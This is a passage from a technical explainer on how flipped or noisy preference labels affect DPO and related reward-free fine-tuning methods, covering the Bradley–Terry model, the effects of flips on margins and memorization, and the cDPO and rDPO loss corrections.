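# Wrong preference labels and their effect on fine-tuning without a reward model

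## Preference labels and fine-tuning without a reward model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, show a judge two answers to the same prompt, and record which one the judge prefers. The judge may be a person or another model. Developers then use many thousands of these records to train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Both kinds of judge sometimes choose the worse answer, and nothing in the record distinguishes these errors from correct choices.

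The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first uses the preference records to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then trains the language model to score well. Since 2023 many developers have skipped the reward model and trained the language model on the records directly. The main method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO). *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant, describes DPO's objective as "the foundation for modern preference alignment methods". Without a reward model, a wrong record affects the language model directly. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some adjust the training formula for the expected share of errors, some give doubtful records less weight, some clean the data first, and some doubt that most of the disputed records are errors.

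### One pair, from prompt to label

A prompt might ask for a summary of a long Reddit post. The starting model writes two summaries. Summary A gives the main point in one sentence, while summary B takes twice the length and repeats itself. A labeller compares them and marks A as better. The prompt, the two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. Researchers write the prompt as $x$, the chosen answer (here A) as $y_w$, for "win", and the rejected answer (here B) as $y_l$, for "lose". The training data usually contain only this information, without the labeller's reason, degree of confidence or name.

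*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected human preference labels for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test and gave them detailed instructions for each task. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to infer what the user wanted. Each ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add many related errors to the data. Despite the screening and instructions, the labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

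A reward model can take the labeller's place. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. A smaller model then wrote eight summaries per post, and the large model picked winners and losers in a knockout tournament. On human comparisons that it had not seen, this ranking model matched the human choice 73.23% of the time; a version that scored each summary on its own managed 71.34%. That is about as often as the researchers who collected the original comparisons agreed among themselves. (Training on such pairs still counts as reward-free here, since the language model never trains against a score, although a reward model stands behind the labels.)

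The remaining option is an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that compares the answers using a written rubric. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published estimates for humans, reward models and AI judges, and all three produce many disputed labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the two stages of RLHF

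To learn from labels one needs an assumption that connects them to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

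The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If summary A's reward exceeds B's by 1, a labeller picks A about 73% of the time. If it exceeds B's by 3, the labeller picks A about 95% of the time, and if the rewards are equal, 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

There is less agreement about the source of the randomness in preference labels than about the formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a difference in quality plus random noise that follows a logistic distribution. On that account, labellers make mistakes, most often on pairs that are close in quality. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness to which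 person is asked. If 27% of people prefer the longer summary, then 27% of the labels will favour it without anyone having made a mistake.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number captures all of an answer's quality, and it makes no difference who does the labelling. These assumptions often fail in practice, so a dataset can depart from the model even when nobody has mislabelled an answer by accident.

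RLHF uses the model in its first stage. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi$ by minimizing, over all pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is small when the network scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. In the second stage they train the language model against those scores. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability with which a model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The aim is

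$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the new model would drift towards text that the reward model scores unreliably. Developers usually solve this optimization problem with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has to generate fresh answers throughout training and keep several networks in memory. DPO is appealing largely because it avoids this.

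### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the second-stage problem has an exact solution on paper. For any reward $r$, the best model is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The policy $\pi_r$ multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is optimal.

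The solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But one can run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of an answer is thus, up to a constant, the log of how much more probable the best model makes it than the reference model does. And Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. What is left, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal one, is the margin:

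$$u = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The margin $u$ measures how strongly the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the observed label is $\sigma(u)$, and the DPO loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log \sigma(u)$.

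At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of summary A by 2 and lowers that of summary B by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$. Then $u = 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and the loss falls to about 0.47. If the labeller had marked B instead, the two summaries would swap places in the formula, and the same model would have $u = -0.5$ and a loss of about 0.97.

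In theory, this shortcut leads to the same model as RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the two objectives have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the preferences, provided that the reward-model loss has a minimum at finite rewards. The proof concerns ideal solutions, so it doesn't show how the two procedures behave on a finite dataset with wrong labels.

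Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference model. When that model is unavailable, as is often the case with public datasets, they build a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. A wrong label then affects both the reference model and the DPO loss.

### IPO and SLiC

Other methods without a reward model keep the margin but change the loss function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC each apply an old loss function from statistical classification to this margin. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO the squared loss and SLiC the hinge loss.

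| Method | Loss on one pair | Where the push on the margin stops |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(u)$ | nowhere; it only weakens as $u$ grows |
| IPO | $(u - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ | at $u = \tfrac{1}{2}$; beyond that, it reverses |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - u)$ | at $u = 1$ |

IPO, or identity preference optimization, comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who objected that the DPO loss has no finite best margin for a pair whose label always points the same way. Their squared loss gives the margin a fixed target and penalizes overshooting it. (Tang and colleagues write the target as 1 rather than ½, which amounts to a different scale for $\beta$.)

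SLiC, or sequence likelihood calibration, uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin passes a threshold, so the pair has no further effect. The table shows a form that is directly comparable to DPO. The original version, by Zhao and colleagues, compared the two answers' log-probabilities without a reference model and added a term that keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for reproducing a target text.

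### Flipped labels and kinds of error

A flipped label marks the worse answer of a pair as the better one, and the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs in a dataset whose labels are flipped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer is the one with the higher reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this is also the answer labellers pick more than half the time.

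Researchers define label noise in two ways that are easy to confuse. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy whenever it contradicts the order of the true rewards. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat a label drawn from the Bradley–Terry model as the true preference and define $\varepsilon$ as the chance that it is later flipped. Suppose summary A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and a labeller picks B, which has a 27% probability under the Bradley–Terry model. Gao and colleagues would count that label as noise, while Chowdhury and colleagues would count it as ordinary data that the standard DPO loss already accounts for. A dataset with a 20% flip rate therefore contains more labels that contradict the true rewards under the second definition than under the first.

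The errors also differ in where they fall.

*Uniform random flips* reverse the label on every pair with the same probability $\varepsilon$, however obvious the right answer is. A labeller who presses the wrong button makes this kind of error. Most of the theory assumes uniform flips and takes $\varepsilon$ to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

*Errors on close pairs* become more likely as the gap in reward between the two answers shrinks. Gao and colleagues model them with a labeller who prefers the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap and $\gamma$ is a temperature. Raising $\gamma$ makes the labeller more erratic. With $\gamma = 1$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, the labeller errs on 45% of pairs whose gap is 0.2 and on fewer than 5% of pairs whose gap is 3. A second version, intended to imitate an inaccurate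 reward model, adds Gaussian noise to each answer's reward and prefers the answer with the higher total. It also errs mostly where the gap is small. Each of these errors should do less damage, since confusing two nearly equal answers teaches the model little that is false.

*Errors that depend on content* follow some feature of the answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked only which summary better covers the important information, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than humans did. Such a judge would tend to choose summary B in the example and make the same choice on similar pairs. Collecting more data averages out random flips but reinforces a bias that the labels share. The noise models in the study by Gao and colleagues all draw errors independently of what the answers contain, so none of them represents this kind of error.

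### Injected noise as a research method

Nobody knows for certain which labels in an ordinary dataset are wrong, so researchers introduce errors deliberately. They take pairs whose labels they trust and flip the labels on a known share of them. They then train one model on the altered data and another on the original data, and compare the results.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied wrong preference labels using film reviews from IMDb. A small language model, GPT-2 large, received the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of a review and wrote four continuations, which give six pairs. The goal was to write positive reviews, so a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers dropped every pair whose scores were within 0.1 of each other and kept 12,000 pairs, 10,000 of them for training. Then they reversed preferences at random with probability 0.4. After training, the same classifier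 scored the new model's reviews, and the researchers used the average score to measure performance.

Sentiment is an unusually simple target. For summaries and dialogue, Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model wrote eight answers per prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A simulated labeller marked each pair using one of the noise models above. To reach a target error rate such as 20%, they raised the noise setting in small steps on 1,000 sample prompts until the labels contradicted the gold model that often. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model ($\gamma = 1$), the flip rate is between 20% and 25% for Reddit summaries and just under 30% for the dialogue data, though these values depend on the scale of the gold model's scores.

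They measured the outcome by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer beats the starting model's answer:

$$w = \frac{N_{\text{win}}}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of test prompts, and $N_{\text{win}}$ is the number of prompts $x$ on which the trained model's answer $y$ gets a higher gold-model score $r^*$ than the starting model's answer $y'$, so that $r^*(x,y) > r^*(x,y')$. A win rate of 50% means that training produced no improvement on this measure.

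When a gold model supplies the labels, those left unflipped are correct by definition, but the experiment measures how well training recovers the gold model's preferences, which only approximate those of people. Flipping human labels directly avoids that substitution, but human labels already contain errors. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the true error rate rises from 25% in the "no noise" comparison to $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 35\%$.

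Where no true reward exists, a human or an AI judge has to decide which output wins, and the judge's errors affect the result. Rafailov and colleagues checked this by having people and GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO model with those from a PPO model. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time with a simple prompt, which would have made PPO the winner, and 54% with a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results.

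## What a wrong label does to the trained model

Training on a pair with a flipped label makes the worse answer more probable and the better one less probable. How much this affects the finished model depends on the other pairs. If many correct labels cover the same comparison, they outweigh the flipped one, and the model learns the right preference, but less strongly. If the model can fit each pair separately, it can learn the wrong preference in full.

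### Unlimited data: weaker preferences in the right order

Suppose that labellers judge the same two answers again and again, without limit. Let $P$ be the probability that a label drawn from the Bradley–Terry model favours the first answer, and let chance then flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$. A recorded label favours the first answer in two cases: the original label did and no flip occurred, or the original label favoured the second answer and a flip reversed it. The probability of one or the other is

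$$q = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = P + (1-2P)\,\varepsilon.$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, proved that DPO's optimal model reproduces $q$ instead of $P$. The expected loss on the pair is $-q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$, and its slope in $u$ is $\sigma(u) - q$. The slope is zero where $\sigma(u) = q$, so the best margin is the log-odds of the recorded label:

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

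Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same margin in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. For a pair with $P = 0.9$, a flip rate of 20% lowers the probability to $0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.74$ and the margin from $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ to $\log(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$.

The order of the two answers survives. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)(P-\tfrac12)$, which has the same sign as $P - \tfrac12$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half. What changes is the strength of the preference, and it changes unevenly:

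| True preference $P$ | Best margin, no flips | Best margin, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 1.00 | no finite value | 1.39 |

Close calls keep about 60% of their margin, a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. Strong preferences run into a ceiling at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. A pair in which one summary is clearly better and a pair in which the other summary is useless therefore end up with similar margins. (A developer who knows $\varepsilon$ can adjust the loss to undo this.)

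In the temperature model of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, errors on close pairs shrink every margin by the same factor and impose no ceiling. The log-odds of the recorded label are $\Delta/\gamma$, the gap in reward divided by the temperature. Since the margin already contains $\beta$, the result is the model that ordinary Bradley–Terry labels would have produced with $\beta$ multiplied by $\gamma$. With unlimited data, a lower $\beta$ could fully reverse the effect of this noise.

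Neither result covers errors that favour one kind of answer. Qu and colleagues give a more general formula, $q = (1-\varepsilon_0)P + \varepsilon_1(1-P)$, in which labels for the first answer flip at rate $\varepsilon_0$ and labels for the second flip at rate $\varepsilon_1$. Both rates may vary from pair to pair. Suppose a judge who likes long answers reverses 60% of the labels that favour a short first answer and none of the others. With $P = 0.9$, the recorded probability is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, so the model learns the wrong order.

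The formula also treats each pair independently, which isn't quite right when the data compare the same answers several times. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.9. With 20% of labels flipped, the best margin for each of those pairs is 1.05. DPO margins are differences, so they must add up, which makes the margin of A over C 2.09, but the formula gives 1.34 for that pair. No model can match all three margins, so DPO training produces a compromise. Rankings of several answers, like InstructGPT's, create many such chains of comparisons.

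### The pull of a contradicted pair

With finite data, the course of training matters as well as its ideal end point. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term moves the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and the weight $\sigma(-u)$ scales the update. At the start of training, every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the model has since learned to favour concise summaries with a margin of 2. A new pair of this type with a correct label has $u = 2$ and a weight of 0.12. If the label is flipped, $u = -2$ and the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large.

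Liang and colleagues call this weighting aggressive and argue that it can amplify noise. But the large weight also corrects the model when the model is wrong and the label is right. The weight depends only on the margin, which looks the same whether the error is in the model or the label.

The flipped pairs' extra pull limits what the model can learn from the correct ones. Suppose the better answer would always win without flips, 20% of labels are flipped, and the model can't tell which. At a margin of $m$ in favour of the better answers, the correct pairs pull with a total weight of $0.8\,\sigma(-m)$ and the flipped ones with $0.2\,\sigma(m)$. These weights are equal when $e^m = 4$, so the margin levels off at $m = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, the ceiling shown in the table. At a margin of 2, the flipped pairs have a total weight of 0.18 and the correct ones 0.10, so training pushes the margin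 back down.

At the balance point the average loss is $0.8 \times 0.22 + 0.2 \times 1.61 \approx 0.50$, the lowest a model can reach if it treats flipped and correct pairs alike. To lower its training loss further, the model has to memorize flipped pairs. It does this by using something peculiar to a flipped pair, such as a name in the prompt or an odd phrase in one answer, to reverse its preference there while keeping the general rule elsewhere.

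By the same calculation, flipping 20% of the labels lowers IPO's best common margin from 0.5 to 0.3. The flips don't lower the margin for SLiC. Its hinge loss has a gradient of the same size for every pair below the threshold, so the correctly labeled 80% still raise the margin to 1. The drawback is that SLiC sets the same target for slight and strong preferences.

### Memorization and its timing

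*How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) cites an earlier finding that a standard image classifier can memorize a training set with any share of wrong labels and then do badly on new images. Networks usually memorize wrong labels late in training. According to *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023), correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient early in training, and the error on wrongly labelled examples rises at first. Later this dominance fades, the network fits the wrong labels, and its test performance gets worse. Stopping before that point keeps most of the benefit of training.

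*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a counterexample in which networks learning arithmetic tasks memorized noisy labels before they fitted the clean ones. A small network showed the same order on images of handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that a noisy label can produce a larger gradient than a clean one. This can also happen in DPO, but only once the margins have grown, because all pairs start with equal weight. The experiments also used the full dataset to compute each gradient, whereas language-model training normally uses small batches. It is hard to say how far the result applies to DPO training of language models.

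The closest evidence on DPO comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), which followed three sizes of model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Here, a model ranks one answer above another if it gives that answer a higher probability, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. Over five epochs (passes through the data) of training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss fell steadily, but DPO rarely changed a pair's ranking before the model began to overfit. It corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had initially ranked against the label. Mostly it widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked as labeled.

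This is mildly reassuring about flipped labels, because a wrong label seldom reverses the model's ranking in a short run if the starting model already makes the better answer more probable. But the same resistance to change keeps correct labels from fixing the model's mistakes, and a wrong label can still shift probability towards the worse answer without changing which answer is more probable. The experiment used the dataset's own labels, so it doesn't show how many known flips the models memorized.

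The model's disagreement with a label before memorizing it is a limited way to detect flipped pairs. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider an ideal observer who knows a pair's true margin $d$, sees one label, and has to decide whether it was flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the observer errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This probability is 12% at a margin of 2 and 40% at a margin of 0.4.

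A model in mid-training is less able than this observer to tell flipped pairs from correct ones. Liang and colleagues calculated that, with 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, the model's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of DPO's optimum to guarantee that a correct pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that, with 20% injected flips, its estimate of flip probability ranked a random flipped pair above a random unmodified one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

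### Generalization after finitely many steps

Most theory describes a model that has reached the minimum of its loss, but developers usually stop training well before that. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse this earlier phase for a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. They measure the share of new pairs on which the trained model's margin is zero or has the wrong sign. They cover both uniform random flips and errors on close pairs, using the temperature model described above for the latter.

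The proof assumes a simplified setting in which every answer is one of two tokens. The network turns each prompt into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, which is scaled to lie on a sphere. The prompts are split evenly between two clusters, one for each correct token. Both clusters follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The parameter $k$ measures how tightly they concentrate around their centres, and $2\varphi$ is the angle between the centres. Training changes only the output layer. Im and Li checked some of these assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The embeddings had nearly constant length, and their average cosine similarity to the mean of their own group was 0.96.

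In this setting one can see why early training tolerates flips. At the start all margins are zero, so all pairs pull equally hard. The first steps move the output layer along the difference between two averages: the mean embedding of the prompts labelled for the first token and the mean embedding of those labelled for the second. Uniform flips mix the two groups, which shortens this difference by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ but on average leaves its direction alone. Only the accidents of a finite sample turn it, and these shrink as the number of pairs, $N$, grows. The theorem makes this precise. If

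$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+k}{k}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,k^2}{5(2+k)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second expression. Below the threshold, flips don't raise the bound at all; they raise the amount of data needed to stay below it. That amount grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(k^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, apart from logarithmic factors, so going from 20% to 40% flips takes about nine times as many pairs.

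No ordinary fine-tuning run meets the conditions of the full theorem. It requires $\cos\varphi$ to be smaller than $k/(5(k+2))$, which is always below 0.2, so the cluster centres must lie more than 156 degrees apart. A second condition, $\tan\varphi \le \sqrt{\log N}$, then holds only if $N$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion pairs. For DPO, the theorem's time limit also expires before any margin passes roughly 0.01. The theorem explains a mechanism, but it gives no flip rate that a developer could rely on.

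In Im and Li's simulations with 512-dimensional embeddings, accuracy fell slowly at low flip rates and then roughly in a straight line towards 50%. Tighter clusters and more data both postponed the decline to higher flip rates. Im and Li then trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which contain statements that do or do not express some trait, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. For the trait "willingness to make acausal trades", the mean embeddings of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart, and the model stayed accurate up to a fairly high flip rate. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the distance was 5.1, and accuracy began to fall in a straight line at a much lower flip rate.

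Separation depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both datasets more widely and withstood flipped labels best, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and did worst. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and using a noise-robust loss where it is small. This seems sensible, but their test conditions favour it, because all the pairs in a dataset concern one trait and have very short answers, so a correct label on one statement directly counteracts a flipped label on a similar one. Open-ended dialogues overlap less in this way. The tests also measure how accurately the model tells the two answers apart, which is narrower than the quality of what it writes.

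According to the analysis, early stopping should help because it keeps the model in the phase when flips mainly weaken the signal, before the flipped pairs gain extra weight and the model begins to memorize them. But it also keeps the margins learned from correct labels small, and its benefit depends on the errors being random. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* compared wrong labels spread evenly over all classes with wrong labels that always replace a given class with the same other class. Networks learned the second kind sooner, presumably because those errors follow a pattern that networks can learn. A judge's preference for long answers would produce errors of this second kind.

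### Overfitting when every label looks certain

DPO has no finite best margin when every label on a pair agrees, even if no label is wrong. This objection led Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues to IPO. The implied gap in reward is infinite, so the optimal model gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. The penalty for moving away from the reference model therefore has less and less effect as preferences approach certainty. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but they can look unanimous in a small sample. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labels will all favour it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and with only one label the preference always looks unanimous.

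"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO in an experiment with three possible answers and no prompt. The data held one label per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on a at every regularization strength tested. IPO stayed near the reference model when the regularization was strong.

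The same argument applies to a flipped label, because it looks just as certain as a correct one. The consequences are worse, since overfitting then teaches the model a false preference at full strength instead of exaggerating a true one. A label on the same pair in the opposite direction prevents this. If the data contain the pair once in each direction, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u) - \log\sigma(-u)$, which is lowest at $u = 0$, so the pair doesn't push the model away from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO ignored the reference model in a published example with such a dataset too, but the loss as they state it doesn't imply this. Four correct labels and one flipped label on the same pair give a margin of $\log 4$, as before.

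The argument holds in full only where the model treats each pair as unrelated to the rest. In the three-answer example, every answer has its own parameter. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so similar pairs partly act as repeated labels on one pair, at least until the model starts to memorize. The argument describes the end result of long training on a small dataset better than it describes one or two epochs on a large one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a way to limit the damage. They also suggest that RLHF suffers less, because reward models in practice underfit and never assign the infinite rewards that would fit the data exactly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this point, but its experiments compared only DPO and IPO.

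IPO's finite target limits how far a memorized wrong label can move the model, though it still moves the model in the wrong direction. IPO's squared loss also has a drawback: a pair's pull grows without limit as the model contradicts its label more strongly, while DPO's weight never exceeds 1. The evidence on whether IPO overfits less is mixed. In a small puzzle benchmark, *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), DPO needed a large $\beta$ to limit overfitting, while IPO's accuracy hardly depended on $\beta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found that both methods lost much of the model's earlier ability in mathematics and common-sense reasoning after training on HH-RLHF, and attributes this to a failure of the penalty in both. Neither comparison used injected flips. Im and Li did inject them, and accuracy declined in much the same way under IPO as under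 DPO.

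## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Random flips distort preference labels in a predictable way: at rate $\varepsilon$, they turn a true preference of $P$ into a recorded one of $q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$. Anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can solve this for the true preference:

$$P = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For the pair in the previous section, the correction recovers $P = 0.9$ from $q = 0.74$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The first approach to wrong labels is to build this correction into the loss. Developers then need only the flip rate, and don't have to find the wrong labels, discard data or train a second model. If the flips are random and the rate is right, a model trained on a large enough noisy dataset learns what it would have learned from a clean one.

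Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, proposed a loss of this kind, conservative DPO (cDPO), in a 2023 note. In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues showed that cDPO doesn't undo the effect of the flips, and proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which does.

### Conservative DPO

Putting the model's preference for the recorded choice, $\sigma(u)$, in place of $P$ in the formula for $q$ gives the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label:

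$$m(u) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(u) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-u).$$

One could minimize $-\log m(u)$ directly. cDPO takes the logarithm of each term separately, which gives an upper bound on that loss (by Jensen's inequality):

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(u) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u).$$

This loss is the sum of the DPO loss on the pair as recorded, weighted by $1-\varepsilon$, and the DPO loss on the reversed pair, weighted by $\varepsilon$. This is equivalent to replacing each yes-or-no label with a soft label, a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ that the recorded choice is right. In classification this technique is called label smoothing.

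As a statement of doubt about one isolated pair, the soft label makes sense. If a fifth of all labels are wrong and nothing else is known, the recorded choice has an 80% chance of being right. But a model that learns from many similar pairs has already seen the better answer lose too often, because the flipped labels are in the data. cDPO then allows for the same flips again. At its optimum, the model's preference in the running example is

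$$(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q) = 0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 \approx 0.64,$$

which is further from the true 0.90 than the 0.74 that plain DPO learns.

### Robust DPO

Write $L(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$ for the ordinary DPO loss. Flipping a label turns $u$ into $-u$. The aim is a new loss $\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label, whichever answer that label favours:

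$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = L(u), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(-u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(u) = L(-u).$$

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, removes $\ell(-u)$ and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)$ on the left, because $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. The only solution is the rDPO loss:

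$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(u) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(u) - \varepsilon\,L(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

cDPO adds the loss on the reversed pair, and rDPO subtracts it. Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same formula by looking for a noisy-label probability with the same log-odds as the clean one.

The rDPO loss is unbiased in the sense that its average over correct and flipped labels equals the clean loss. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the model favours the better answer with a margin of 2, so the clean loss is 0.127. The rDPO loss is $-0.540$ if the label is correct and 2.794 if it is flipped, so its average is $0.8 \times (-0.540) + 0.2 \times 2.794 = 0.127$. The same average is 0.527 for DPO and 0.767 for cDPO.

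Since the average rDPO loss equals the clean loss at every margin, both have their minimum in the same place, and with unlimited data the model learns $P$ itself. The gap between the methods widens as the flip rate rises. For a true preference of 0.90, the optimal models learn the following:

| Flip rate | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
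| 40% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

All three keep the two answers in the right order. A developer who cares only about the order, or who lowers $\beta$ to compensate for small margins, loses less than the table suggests.

The loss that cDPO approximates, $-\log m(u)$, deserves more attention than it gets. With unlimited data it also recovers the true preference, because its minimum is at $m(u) = q$, which holds exactly when $\sigma(u) = P$. It never exceeds $-\log\varepsilon$ on any pair, which limits the effect of a single badly contradicted label. Chowdhury and colleagues set it aside because its average differs from the clean loss, and they did not include it in their experiments.

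### What the correction does to each pair

The identity $L(-u) = L(u) + u$ makes the two losses easier to compare:

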